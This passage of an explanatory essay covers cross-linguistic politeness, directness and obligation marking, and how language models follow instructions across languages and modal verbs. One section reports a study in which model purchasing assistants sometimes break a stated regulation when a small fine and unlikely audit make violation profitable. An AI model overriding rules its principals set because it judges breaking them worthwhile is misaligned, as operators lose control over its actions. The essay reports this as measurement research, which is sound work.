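Two students gossiping about a teacher they admire might use the sentence at the bottom left. Japanese also has humble forms, which lower the speaker instead of raising someone else. A shop assistant might say *o-mochi shimasu* ("I'll carry it") about a customer's bag.

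Japanese speakers can make a request more polite by changing its ending. *Kaite* ("write it") is casual. *Kaite kudasai* is the ordinary polite version, and *kudasai* comes from the command form of a respectful verb for "give". *Kaite itadakemasen ka* is more deferential and literally means something like "Can't I humbly receive your writing it?"

### Polite orders and casual pleas

Politeness and obligation strength can vary independently. Announcements on Japanese station platforms use the respectful form *o-sagari kudasai* ("Please stand back"), and passengers understand that standing back is not optional. A Korean police officer clearing a building can order people out with the formal *Jigeum nagasipsio* ("Leave now"). Conversely, the casual Korean *Jebal dowajwo* ("Please help me") can be a desperate plea from someone with no power over the listener.

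Speakers also combine polite address freely with words for obligation. In Nengee, a creole of Suriname and French Guiana, a speaker can tell a chief *Gaanman, u mu yeepi den sama ya* ("Chief, you should help these people"). The word *mu* comes from "must", but the speaker still uses the polite pronoun *u*; according to APiCS, the familiar *i* would be impossible here. An Afrikaans speaker can tell an uncle *Oom moet Oom gedra*, literally "Uncle must behave uncle", avoiding the pronoun "you" out of respect.

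English notices often make requests indirectly. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) gives "Your participation is required" as an example of negative politeness, because the noun "participation" avoids telling the reader directly to take part. The sentence still expresses a very strong obligation, so politeness and obligation can vary separately. Comparing "Could you please join us?" with "You must join us" changes both at once, and a researcher can't tell which of them caused any difference in the response.

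Obligation and politeness are related in actual speech, and tact may be why Japanese speakers seldom use the full form *-nakereba naranai* with "you". But this is the speakers' choice, and the grammar allows other combinations of the two.

### How directly do people ask?

In the 1980s, Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House, Gabriele Kasper and others compared requests and apologies across languages in the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project (CCSARP). According to Indiana University, they studied speakers from the United States, Australia, England, Canada, Denmark, Germany and Israel. Related comparisons include Argentinian Spanish.

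The researchers used discourse-completion tests, written questionnaires in which each item describes a situation and gives a short dialogue with a gap. Participants fill the gap with what they would say. The researchers identify the head act, the smallest part of the answer that could make the request by itself. The head act in "Sorry, Anna, I'm late for work. Could you move your car?" is the question. They classify each head act on a nine-strategy scale, shown here from most to least direct.

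| Strategy | Example | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Imperative or equivalent | Move your car. | Direct |
| Explicit performative | I'm asking you to move your car. | Direct |
| Hedged performative | I'd like to ask you to move your car. | Direct |
| Obligation statement | You'll have to move your car. | Direct |
| Want statement | I want you to move your car. | Direct |
| Suggestion | How about moving your car? | Conventionally indirect |
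| Question about ability or willingness | Could you move your car? | Conventionally indirect |
| Strong hint | Your car is blocking the drive. | Hint |
| Mild hint | I'm late for work. | Hint |

Directness here means how plainly the wording shows what the speaker wants. It differs from obligation strength, since "You'll have to move your car" may well be more binding than "Move your car". It also differs from politeness. Blum-Kulka linked politeness to conventional indirectness but not to hints, which make the hearer work out what the speaker wants.

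Australians made the least direct requests of the groups in an early comparison. According to CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, a teaching page from a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, about 90% of their requests were indirect, mostly using "could you", "would you" or "would you mind". The other 10% or so covered all five direct strategies, so imperatives must have been rarer still. Chalupnik, in *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English*, says speakers of Spanish, Greek, Polish, Russian and Hebrew use direct requests more. But *request strategies across languages* (2013), a blog post, reports that over half of requests in both Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish were conventionally indirect. If that is right, imperatives were a minority in two languages with a reputation for directness.

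Polish and Russian speakers also seem less direct than their reputation suggests, at least in some situations. Ogiermann (2009), in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, gave English, German, Polish and Russian speakers the same scenario and found that all four groups strongly favored conventionally indirect requests. They differed more in how they softened the request, through grammar or added words. Ogiermann explains the directness that does occur in Polish and Russian as a sign of closeness. If so, a bare imperative would be friendly in some settings where it would sound rude to an English speaker.

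The relationship between the speakers can matter more than their language. Saadna (2024), in *Politeness and In-Directness in Algerian and Russian Classroom Requests*, gave a discourse-completion test to 95 Algerians and 53 Russians. In both groups, students asked a teacher indirectly to repeat something, while teachers mostly used direct forms to ask a student to repeat an answer, as the P in the formula predicts. The groups differed when a student wanted to borrow a classmate's pen: the Russians asked indirectly and the Algerians directly. The test included only one situation for each relationship, however, so what was being requested may also have affected this result.

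All of these results depend heavily on questionnaires, which record what people think they would say. Bergman and Kasper compared five studies of apologies and found that people generally gave more explanations in role plays than on paper. They suggest that people find it harder to skip the excuse when the offended person is present. Questionnaires also leave out the follow-up questions and awkward pauses that help shape many real requests. Rose (1992), in *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*, pointed out that the CCSARP concentrated on Western languages. Its scale was designed for languages in which speakers soften a request mainly by changing the kind of sentence. A Korean speaker can use an imperative at the casual or the formal level, and the scale would put both in its first row.

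### Do speakers choose their honorifics?

In Brown and Levinson's theory, speakers assess a risk and choose wording to suit it. The Japanese linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto objected that honorifics don't work like this. In Matsumoto's example, a speaker has to choose a form even to say that today is Saturday: *Kyoo wa doyoobi da* to a friend, *desu* in place of *da* to an acquaintance, and *de gozaimasu* on very formal occasions. Telling people what day it is doesn't threaten their face, so the polite ending has no risk to reduce. Speakers use it because the relationship requires it, somewhat as English grammar requires "is" after "today". Ide calls this discernment. Dimitrova-Galaczi compares it to the everyday view of politeness as following a society's standards of behaviour.

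Matsumoto also questioned whether requests are threats. Japanese people joining a new workplace say *yoroshiku onegai shimasu*, roughly "I ask you to treat me well". Taken literally, this imposes on strangers, but it is polite because it acknowledges that the newcomer depends on them, which honours their position.

One reply is that the formula still predicts a polite ending when someone remarks on the day to the company president. The remark imposes almost nothing (R), but social distance (D) and the listener's power (P) are as high as ever, so the total weight (W) is still high. This prediction is right but loses much of the explanation, because W is supposed to be the weight of a face-threatening act, and the remark isn't one.

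Speakers also choose to depart from the form that convention sets. Russians who switch from *vy* to *ty* during an argument are using the pronoun strategically, and Japanese speakers sometimes drop into plain forms to sound more intimate or to show sudden feeling. English speakers follow such conventions too, as when a soldier calls an officer "sir" while reporting the time. Dimitrova-Galaczi therefore treats the competing views of politeness as interdependent.

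The objection seems right about the ordinary use of verb endings but weaker for the rest of the request. A Japanese employee will probably use polite endings with the boss whatever the topic, but may say *kaite kudasai* when asking for a signature and *kaite itadakemasen ka* when asking for a long letter of recommendation. The endings depend mostly on distance and power, while the construction also depends on the size of the favour. This would explain the puzzle about the pen and the lost weekend. So when a Japanese user types to a chatbot in polite forms, the endings may reflect habit and be weak evidence of how gently the user means the request.

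### Differences within one language

Politeness norms also vary among speakers of the same language. *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) summarises research showing that "please" is routine in British English, while Americans often avoid it, particularly when one person has power over the other. In German, the directness of requests varies with age. A chatbot that treated "please" as a measure of courtesy would tend to rate British users as more courteous than American ones, even if they meant the same thing.

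Apparent differences in politeness can also be differences in word meaning. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) asked 23 British and 26 American participants to judge remarks such as "You've been very helpful". The British participants took "quite" to be weaker than the Americans did, and "very" to be stronger. In a second experiment, a narrator described the same situations, so no speaker had a reason to be polite, and only the difference over "quite" remained.

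The researchers then fitted statistical models of how listeners interpret these words. The fit improved considerably when "quite" could have a different meaning in each country, but not when the two countries could place different weight on kindness. They conclude that both literal meanings and the perceived effort of adding a word differ between the countries. The evidence for the difference in effort is weaker, because the version in which only "quite" differs scores better on one of their two standard measures of fit, the one that penalises complicated models more heavily. The samples were small, and none of the sentences was a request.

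People also change how they ask when the listener is a machine. Coelho et al. (2026) had native German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf with either a human partner or a robotic arm that supposedly understood speech. Participants used both direct and conventionally indirect requests more often with the robot. With the human partner, they asked for information more often and softened their wording in subtler ways. Figures on how Germans make requests of one another may therefore be a poor guide to how they write to a chatbot.

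## How can an effect of grammar be told from weaker skill in a language?

Suppose a chatbot complies with 90% of a set of English commands but only 78% of their Turkish translations. Turkish grammar might be the reason, but translation also changes the vocabulary and length of each prompt, and the model was probably trained on far less Turkish than English. Any of these differences could have caused the gap, so the gap alone is no evidence about obligation or politeness.

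### What translation changes

Language models process text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single bytes. A common English word is usually one token, while a word in a language with little training text may break into many. According to *The African Language Tax* (2026), the same meaning can take up to about fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. *The Token Tax* (2025) covered ten models and five subjects, and found that accuracy fell as the number of tokens per word rose in all 50 comparisons, although the relationship was statistically significant in only 24. It's hard to know how much of this drop the tokens cause, because languages that need many tokens also tend to have little training text.

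Translation can also change the task. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes errors from a system that translated English test prompts into Hindi. One prompt asked for a haiku containing both "mom" and "mother", but the Hindi version asked for *maa* twice. Another asked the model to translate a Chinese sentence into German without using the word "heute" ("today"). The system translated "heute" into Hindi too, so the model had to avoid a Hindi word in a German answer and could hardly fail. The researchers repaired or dropped such prompts.

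Even an accurate translation can change how polite a prompt is. "Write a funny haiku" was translated into Hindi with *likhen*, a subjunctive form that serves as a polite command in written instructions, while the English verb is neither polite nor familiar. Comparing the two prompts therefore means comparing levels of politeness as well as languages.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* that mistranslations lowered accuracy even after allowing for whether the model answered the English original correctly. Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google (2025) found in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* a consistent gap between languages on a standard set of maths problems, then discovered that translation errors and inconsistent ways of extracting the final answer had distorted that gap. Automatic checks catch only some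 translation errors. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a check that compares the numbers in nine translations of each problem, but this check misses cases where a translation keeps a number and drops a detail attached to it.

It is unclear whether machine translation raises or lowers scores. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models the same questions translated by humans and by a language model. The models scored higher on the machine translation in all 23 combinations of test and language. On a reading test, they answered 94.1% correctly in the human translation, 97.7% in the machine translation and 98.8% in English, so changing the translator removed about three quarters of the gap with English. Du, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that language models translate more literally, which keeps the text close to the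 English. But Jayakumar and colleagues cite an earlier finding that machine translation lowered scores by 7–22% compared with prompts adapted to each language. Some English instructions, such as writing in capitals, make no sense in a script that has none.

The effect also varies from question to question. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ranked 250 maths problems by their difficulty for 102 models, separately in each of 11 languages. The standard deviation of a problem's rank across languages averaged about 48 places, compared with about 72 for a random order. Some problems hardly moved, while others went from among the easiest to among the hardest. Correcting for each language's overall difficulty therefore can't fix a test with only a few items.

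### How large the gap is

Several groups have measured how well models follow instructions in different languages. They mostly use instructions that are easy to check, such as "answer in three paragraphs" or "don't use this word", and many build on IFEval, an English test from 2023.

*M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 on prompts written in French, Japanese and Spanish, and scored the responses with scripts. *XIFBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Google Translate to put 558 English instructions into Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, and tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025 with GPT-4o as the judge. Jayakumar and colleagues tested 22 models released between 2024 and late 2025 in 14 South Asian languages. They scored responses with scripts and compared the languages on 321 prompts that native speakers had approved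 in all 14. *IFMTBench* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro, on translation tasks with restrictions. It kept the source text and target language the same and changed only the language of the instruction.

The table gives scores out of 100.

| Study | Model | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dussolle and colleagues | o1 | 86.7 | Spanish 92.7, French 91.3, Japanese 75.7 |
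| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 76.9 | Swahili 65.6 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 | Swahili 1.1 |
| Jayakumar and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | Average of 14 languages 90.0 |
| Jayakumar and colleagues | GPT-5 | 95.0 | Average of 14 languages 88.9 |
| Jayakumar and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B | 54.2 | Average of 14 languages 18.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93 | French 90 (the lowest of six) |
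| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3.5 0.8B | 47 | Korean 36 (the lowest of six) |

Most of the gap between o1's English score and its lower Japanese score comes from the choice of tasks. The Japanese prompts include instructions with no English equivalent, such as avoiding katakana, one of the Japanese scripts. The eight models followed that instruction only 14.3% of the time on average. On the kinds of instruction that appear in both tests, o1 scored 84.8 in Japanese, within two points of its English score.

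The size of GPT-4o's gap between English and Swahili depends on the method of counting. An instruction in this test contains about five requirements on average, and the scores in the table, which show a gap of 11 points, count only responses that met all of them. When Li and colleagues counted requirements individually, GPT-4o met 93.6% in English and 90.8% in Swahili, a gap of about three points.

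Sun and colleagues' results are the most relevant to grammar because their prompts differ only in the language of the instruction. A model's scores in its best and worst instruction languages differed by an average of 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.050 for prompts with several restrictions. The difference was smaller for larger models. For prompts with one restriction, it was about 27% of the average score for Qwen3.5 0.8B, the smallest model, and about 3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

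Models also seem to have less trouble reading the instruction than writing the answer. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with every combination of English, Spanish and Chinese for the instruction, the source text and the response. A response was successful if it had the right meaning, was in the right language and obeyed the restrictions. Changing the instruction's language moved the success rate by 1.8 percentage points, while changing the response's language moved it by 11.3. Most tests change both together, so much of the gap they measure between languages may have nothing to do with how models read instructions.

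None of these instruction-following tests includes a model from the second half of 2026. Du and colleagues tested recent models in November 2026, but on tasks that involve choosing between options, such as whether a request is harmful. All 25 models were less accurate in each of 13 other languages than in English, by 3.5 points on average and 7.8 in Tamil. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, and none of the others lost more than 5.7. The strongest general models may now have very small gaps between English and other widely used languages, but a researcher would have to measure the gap for each model and language.

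All of these tests measure whether a model meets a restriction, but none vary how strongly the prompt expresses it, for example by comparing "You must use three paragraphs" with "You should use three paragraphs". GPT-5 could score 88.9 in the South Asian languages whether it treats their command forms as more binding than English ones, less binding, or equally binding.

### Comparing forms within each language

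To isolate the effect of grammar, researchers need to vary the form of the instruction within each language and then compare the effects across languages. *Sweet Talkers* (2026) reports that Leidinger and colleagues varied the grammatical mood of prompts while keeping the meaning the same, and found that models often did better with commands and questions than with statements. The next step is to run the same comparison in another language.

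Suppose the instruction limits the length of an answer. It could be an imperative or a declarative, which is a plain statement:

| | Imperative | Declarative |
|---|---|---|
| English | Use at most three sentences. | The answer has at most three sentences. |
| Turkish | En fazla üç cümle kullan. | Cevap en fazla üç cümleden oluşur. |

Now suppose a model complies at the following rates, which are invented for illustration:

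| | Imperative | Declarative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 92% | −2 points |
| Turkish | 78% | 88% | −10 points |

A researcher who had tested only the imperatives would have found a gap of 12 points between the languages. But the declaratives have a gap of 4 points too, which probably reflects weaker Turkish in general. The remaining 8 points are the interaction effect, the amount by which the effect of form changes with the language:

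(78 − 88) − (90 − 92) = −10 − (−2) = −8

This calculation cancels out anything that lowers both Turkish scores by the same number of points, such as a shortage of Turkish training text. *Imperative Interference* (2026), a paper on translated system prompts, argues that the force of the imperative depends on the language. That is a claim about an interaction between the imperative and language, so a gap between translated commands would not be enough to support it.

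The calculation can't remove a weakness that affects only one of the forms. A model might have been trained on many Turkish statements but few Turkish commands, since encyclopedias and news reports contain far more statements. It could then misread commands more often, and the interaction would still be −8 even if the model treated every command it understood as fully binding.

Estimating an interaction also takes a lot of data, because each of the four percentages has its own sampling error. With 200 prompts in each of the four conditions, the 95% confidence interval for this result would run from about −17 to +1, which includes zero. With 321, the number that Jayakumar and colleagues had for each language, it would run from about −15 to −1, and with 1,000, from about −12 to −4. These intervals assume that the prompts are independent, and using the same tasks in every condition would usually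 narrow them.

### Why the scale matters

Percentage points are easy to understand, but they can be misleading when one language starts much closer to 100% than the other. A model that complies with 98% of English declaratives can improve by at most two points. Statisticians therefore often use log-odds. The odds of a 90% success rate are 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. In general:

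log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where *p* is the proportion of successes. In the example, the imperative lowers the log-odds by 0.25 in English and by 0.73 in Turkish, so the interaction is about −0.48. Both scales agree that the imperative does more harm in Turkish, but they don't always agree. The first row below repeats the example, and the other two are also invented.

| English, declarative to imperative | Turkish, declarative to imperative | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
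|---|---|---|---|
| 92% to 90% | 88% to 78% | −8 | −0.48 |
| 95% to 92% | 75% to 64.5% | −7.5 | 0 |
| 98% to 95% | 70% to 60% | −7 | +0.51 |

In the second row, the imperative lowers the log-odds by 0.5 in both languages. This is a drop of 3 points in English but 10.5 in Turkish, because the same change in log-odds changes a percentage more when the percentage is nearer to 50%. The interaction of −7.5 points comes entirely from the model's weaker Turkish, which the design was supposed to remove as a factor. In the third row, the imperative does more harm in Turkish when the harm is measured in points, but more in English when it is measured in log-odds.

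Ratios have a similar problem. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) tested what models do when instructions conflict. It divided each score by the score for the same task without a conflict, so that models weren't penalized for being weak at the task. The correction is sensible, but applied to the third row it gives different answers for successes and failures. Turkish looks worse if we compare success rates, which fall to 97% of their former value in English and 86% in Turkish. If we compare failure rates, English looks worse, because its rate rises by a factor of 2.5 (from 2% to 5%) and the Turkish rate by a factor of 1.33 (from 30% to 40%).

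Log-odds seem better for deciding whether grammar works differently in two languages, but using them assumes that the effects of weaker skill in a language and of a grammatical form add up on that scale. The simplest statistical model that Dhar and colleagues fitted makes a similar assumption, with the log-odds of a correct answer equal to the language model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Points are more useful to a business that wants to know how many extra Turkish instructions its chatbot will ignore. It would be best to report both and choose the main scale before seeing the results.

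A scale is of little use when a model almost never fails. Moon and colleagues found that GPT-5 kept more than 95% of its score in every language, which left little variation to explain. Researchers will need harder instructions to test the strongest models.

### Controls

Native speakers should first rate how strong an obligation each sentence expresses in its context and, separately, how polite it is. A model that obeys Turkish *kullanmalısın* less often than "you must use" may be interpreting it correctly, since the suffix can also mean "should". The Turkish command *kullan* in the example is familiar and *kullanın* is the polite form, while English "use" covers both. Jayakumar and colleagues had one native speaker per language. That may be enough to catch nonsensical prompts, but judgements of tone vary more between people, so these ratings would need several speakers per language.

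Researchers could also use the ratings for a better test than comparing two forms, which differ in length and frequency as well as strength. They could use five or six forms in each language, from mild advice to a strict requirement, and check whether compliance rises with the ratings. If it rose steeply in English and stayed flat in Turkish, differences in length would be a much less plausible explanation.

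Each item needs several translations by different people, because an unlucky choice of word can look like an effect of grammar, as the findings of Du and colleagues and of Dhar and colleagues suggest. The same translator should write both the imperative and the declarative version of an item and change as little as possible between them. If one translator wrote the commands and another the statements, the difference between the translators could easily be as large as the effect of grammar.

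Researchers also have to check whether the model understood the instruction. In a separate conversation in the same language, they can ask it what the writer wants. They should do this for every form, since a model may understand Turkish statements better than Turkish commands. If it misunderstands one version of an item, they should drop all four versions. A model can understand an instruction without fully complying with it. In one task, Zhan and colleagues asked models to extract the final valid detail, such as a time or place, from a text with several corrections. The models gave the right detail 93.7% of the time but obeyed the restrictions on the answer only 79.6% of the time. With harmful requests, the check also helps distinguish refusal from incomprehension. However, a model that correctly reports that the writer wants three sentences may still have misjudged how much the length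 matters to the writer.

Finally, the scoring should work equally well in every language. In the test by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o's judgements matched human annotators' 95.8% of the time for English and 92.3% for Swahili. If the error rate is the same for both forms within a language, it distorts the interaction less than a simple comparison of languages, but it still makes the result less clear. Scoring programs are more consistent, but they don't automatically treat languages equally. Dussolle and colleagues dropped word limits for Japanese, and Jayakumar and colleagues had to add software to find where sentences end in Indian scripts. Sun and colleagues searched responses for required terms, then needed a language model to recheck the failures in case a term appeared with a different ending.

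Asking for every answer in English would make scoring easier, but Jayakumar and colleagues found that models told to use English often answered in the language of the prompt, or used English but ignored the rules about capital letters. Even for Hindi, the gap on these prompts was 28 points, compared with 11 to 16 on other kinds. Asking for answers that contain hardly any language, such as a number, a date or a list of codes, would be safer. In the extraction task used by Zhan and colleagues, where most answers were times, numbers or names, models did as well in Chinese as in English.

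## Do models recognise how binding an instruction is?

Researchers have changed "must" to "should" in English to test whether models respond differently, but the multilingual tests of instruction following did not include this change. In English, researchers either ask a model to judge a sentence that contains the word or put the word in the model's instructions and see what the model does. The second method is closer to what matters in practice, and its results are more reassuring.

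### Asking a model about "must"

*Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) used two sets of 445 English items. One set pairs a role with one of its duties, such as a laboratory technician who keeps samples sealed until testing. The other describes everyday actions that nobody is obliged to perform, such as putting extra protein powder in a daughter's shake. The researchers made versions of each item with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to", then told seven models to answer 1 if the sentence was deontic and 0 if it wasn't.

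GPT-4o labelled 2% of the everyday sentences as deontic when they had no modal and 98% when they had one. For the role sentences, the share rose from 6% to 99%, so GPT-4o also missed nearly all the duties that no modal marked. On the everyday sentences, the share rose by almost as much for most of the other models, though Llama 3.1 8B reached only 54%.

Averaged over the models, the share of positive answers for everyday sentences was 0.86 with "must", 0.83 with "ought to", 0.79 with "should" and 0.64 with "have to". "Have to" may have come last because it often describes the pressure of circumstances, as it did in the Australian recordings, and so sounds less like a duty. Park and colleagues think the order reflects the strength of the modals, but "have to" is normally at least as strong as "should".

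People also responded to "must", but much less than GPT-4o did. One hundred participants each rated five pairs of sentences, with and without the word. Their average rating of obligation rose from 1.90 to 3.33 for everyday sentences and from 3.11 to 4.17 for role sentences. GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.10 to 4.90 and from 0.30 to 4.95. The participants' scale started at 1 and GPT-4o's at 0. As a share of the scale used, the rise for everyday sentences was about 36% for people and 96% for GPT-4o.

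Park and colleagues conclude that models judge obligations by keywords and pay too little attention to context. However, the question they asked the models weakens this inference. A linguist might well call "I ought to put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake" deontic and answer 1, because it does express an obligation, if a trivial one. The same linguist might answer 0 for a technician who says "I keep samples sealed", which only reports a habit. Park and colleagues instead asked the human participants whether the context of the sentence implied an obligation.

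Other results in the paper support this objection. When asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Exaone 8B answered yes for almost none of the everyday sentences, with or without a modal. This isn't conclusive, because hardly anything mandates compliance in all cases, so a model could answer no every time and almost always be right. But it does show that "must" doesn't automatically make these models answer yes. The remaining models still answered yes more often when a modal was present, which is harder to defend.

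Examples also helped a lot. Park and colleagues showed the models two sentences labelled as obligations and two labelled as not, one of which was "Parents should bring flowers to a dinner party", and asked them to reason before answering. The average share of positive answers fell from 0.88 to 0.28 for everyday sentences with modals but stayed at 0.95 for role sentences. With just one example of each kind, GPT-4o fell from 0.62 to 0.08. Its answers were not very stable even without examples, since it had scored 0.98 in the main experiment. Because two examples removed most of its bias, GPT-4o seems to have misunderstood what "deontic" meant. This doesn't explain every model's bias, because Qwen2 7B was still at 0.47 after four examples and reasoning.

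Another of the paper's experiments is more relevant to instructions. In 110 short scenarios, somebody has an obligation and then can't easily meet it. For example, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank but has to leave town for a family emergency. The models had to answer whether the obligation still held. Adding modals made little difference and didn't consistently push the answers towards yes, even though modals almost completely determined how the models labelled a sentence.

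### Changing the verb in a rule

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested what models do when the wording of a rule changes. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant and had to recommend one of five printer toner suppliers. The system prompt asked for good value. It also included a note from the legal department saying that a state regulation "requires" purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800.

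The researchers then replaced the verb and collected up to 25 answers from each model for each wording. The table gives the percentage of answers that recommended a certified supplier. The averages weight the twelve models equally.

| Wording | Average, no fine mentioned | Average, small fine | GPT-OSS-120B, no fine | Grok 4.1 Fast, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| must use | 94.5 | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
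| should use | 92.5 | 75.6 | 100 | 100 |
| recommends | 66.6 | 63.4 | 100 | 8 |
| encourages | 59.3 | 58.2 | 100 | 0 |

When the note didn't mention a fine, "must" and "should" had almost the same effect, probably because the task was too easy. Most models obeyed both every time. In the second column, the note added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly the amount the company would save by breaking the rule. "Must" then did better than "should" in ten models and tied at 100% in the other two. Twenty-five answers are too few to establish a difference for any one model, but ten differences in the same direction are unlikely to be chance. The models seem to treat "must" as somewhat more binding, and the difference shows when they have a reason to disobey.

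The larger drop is between "should" and "recommends", and it is especially large for Grok. Grok wasn't clearly wrong, because a recommendation is optional and a certificate that nearly doubles the price is a fair reason to ignore one. GPT-OSS-120B, which obeyed every verb, may have misread the rule instead. Okamoto and colleagues didn't put the same choice to human purchasing staff, so their results can't show which model came closer to an ordinary reading. Most models still gave the recommendation considerable weight, given that none of them chose a certified supplier more than 8% of the time when the prompt contained no regulation.

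All these sentences report a rule that somebody else made. An order from the business itself ("You must use certified suppliers") might produce a different pattern.

### What models write

Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted seven expressions of obligation, including "must", "should", "have to" and "need to", in texts by people and by models. The largest collections were narratives based on New York Times articles (about ten million words in total) and answers to questions (about 23 million). The researchers also had GPT-4o write 150 short stories and 150 school essays from prompts that people had already answered.

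People used these expressions more in all four collections. The difference was modest in the narratives (13.5 per 10,000 words against 9.9) and the answers (29.2 against 21.8), but large in the stories (25.7 against 7.6) and the essays (52.9 against 25.3). Claude Sonnet 4.6, given the same story prompts, used 9.7 per 10,000 words. In a separate benchmark covering eight other models, people also used them more on average in all ten kinds of text.

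The shortfall didn't apply to every expression. These are the rates per 10,000 words, averaged over the narratives and the answers:

| Expression | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |

Hart and colleagues attribute the pattern to training on formal, edited prose, in which writers seldom tell anyone what they "have to" do. Their check gives this only partial support. If models had picked up the habits of books, they should come closest to human rates for the expressions that have become more common in books since 1960, but across the seven expressions the correlation was weak and in the opposite direction (−0.31). The counts also include uses unrelated to obligation. One of the human stories contains "must be a witch", which the paper lists among its obligation forms, although it is surely a conclusion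 about somebody's character.

A model that rarely writes "have to" may still recognise its force, just as many people who never write "shall" understand it in a lease. A model's style depends heavily on the later stages of training, in which raters may prefer advice that sounds less bossy. Its interpretation of "have to" can draw on all its pretraining data, which includes many sentences by people who use the phrase constantly. Writing habits also change with the task. GPT-4o used "need to" 0.3 times per 10,000 words in the school essays, where students used it 7.7 times, but that is no reason to think it stops understanding the phrase when asked for an essay.

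### Finding the rule-breaker

The Wason selection task, a classic puzzle in psychology, tests whether people can work out what would break a rule. Participants see four cards and a rule, and choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. Suppose the rule is that a card with an odd number on one side has a capital letter on the other, and the cards include 7, D and d. The right choices are 7, which might have a small letter behind it, and d, which might have an odd number behind it. Fewer than 10% of people get this right. People do much better when the rule is "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where the cards to check are the one with blood and the one without gloves.

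*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 80 problems with deontic rules like the nurse's and 80 with descriptive rules like the one about numbers. An answer counted as correct only if it contained both right cards and no others. Every model did better on the deontic rules with every prompt, by 5 to 41 percentage points. With the simplest prompt, GPT-OSS-120B solved all the deontic problems and 70% of the descriptive ones, Qwen3 14B solved 97.5% and 52.5%, and the small Gemma 3 4B solved 17.5% and 12.5%.

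The result resembles the human one, but it doesn't show that the models were responding to "must", because the two sets of rules differ in subject as well as wording. The deontic rules are about nurses, guards and lawyers, while the descriptive ones pair prime numbers with small letters or multiples of three with musical instruments. The models' training data includes a great deal about nurses and gloves, so familiar subject matter could explain the result. Isolating the effect of "must" would require pairs such as "If the lamp is on, the visitor must enter the room" and "If the lamp is on, the visitor enters the room".

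The test also doesn't measure obligation strength, because models only have to identify what would count as a violation. Abe and colleagues left out permissions ("the visitor is allowed to enter"), since nothing can violate them and the right answer would be to turn over no cards. Including them would have been useful, because a model that turned cards over anyway would be treating "may" as "must".

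Weaker models tended to choose cards that matched the words of the rule, even when the rule negated those words. Given a rule about what a lawyer needs to do if the car is *not* in front of the building, Gemma 3 27B chose the card with the car in front of the building. So some models match words instead of working out what a rule requires, though Qwen3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B hardly ever made this mistake with deontic rules.

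### Requests that look like statements

A speaker can also leave out both the obligation word and the imperative. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote English requests to an email assistant as hints, stated needs or observations, and checked that each version still expressed the same request. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the success rate fell by 10.7 points from 90.7% on 90 email tasks, and by 22.4 points from 52.7% on 50 conversations. Accuracy in answering questions about old emails fell by only 3.2 points. Rewriting the requests in plain, direct language lowered scores by less than three points on every test, so rewording alone was not the main cause of the larger drops.

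The assistants mostly failed by leaving out required actions, and the number of wrong actions barely increased. They may have treated hints as less binding than commands, but they may also have missed the request or lost track of the details, and Chen and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Speakers use hints to leave the hearer room not to act, so a careful human assistant might have checked before deleting anything.

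Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem more directly in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*. They wrote 240 items in pairs, with each pair using the same Korean statement in two situations. In one pair, a husband says "It's nice outside" because his wife has asked about the weather, and a wife says it to a husband who has been lying on the sofa all day. Twelve models from 2023 and 2024 and 52 Korean adults chose what the speaker was doing from four options, which always included the literal and the indirect reading.

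People scored 77.6% overall, and the best model, Claude 3 Opus, scored 71.9%. Statements that work as directives, like the wife's, were the hardest kind for people (72.5%) and for eleven of the twelve models. Claude 3 Opus scored 63.3% on these and Mistral Large scored 37.5%.

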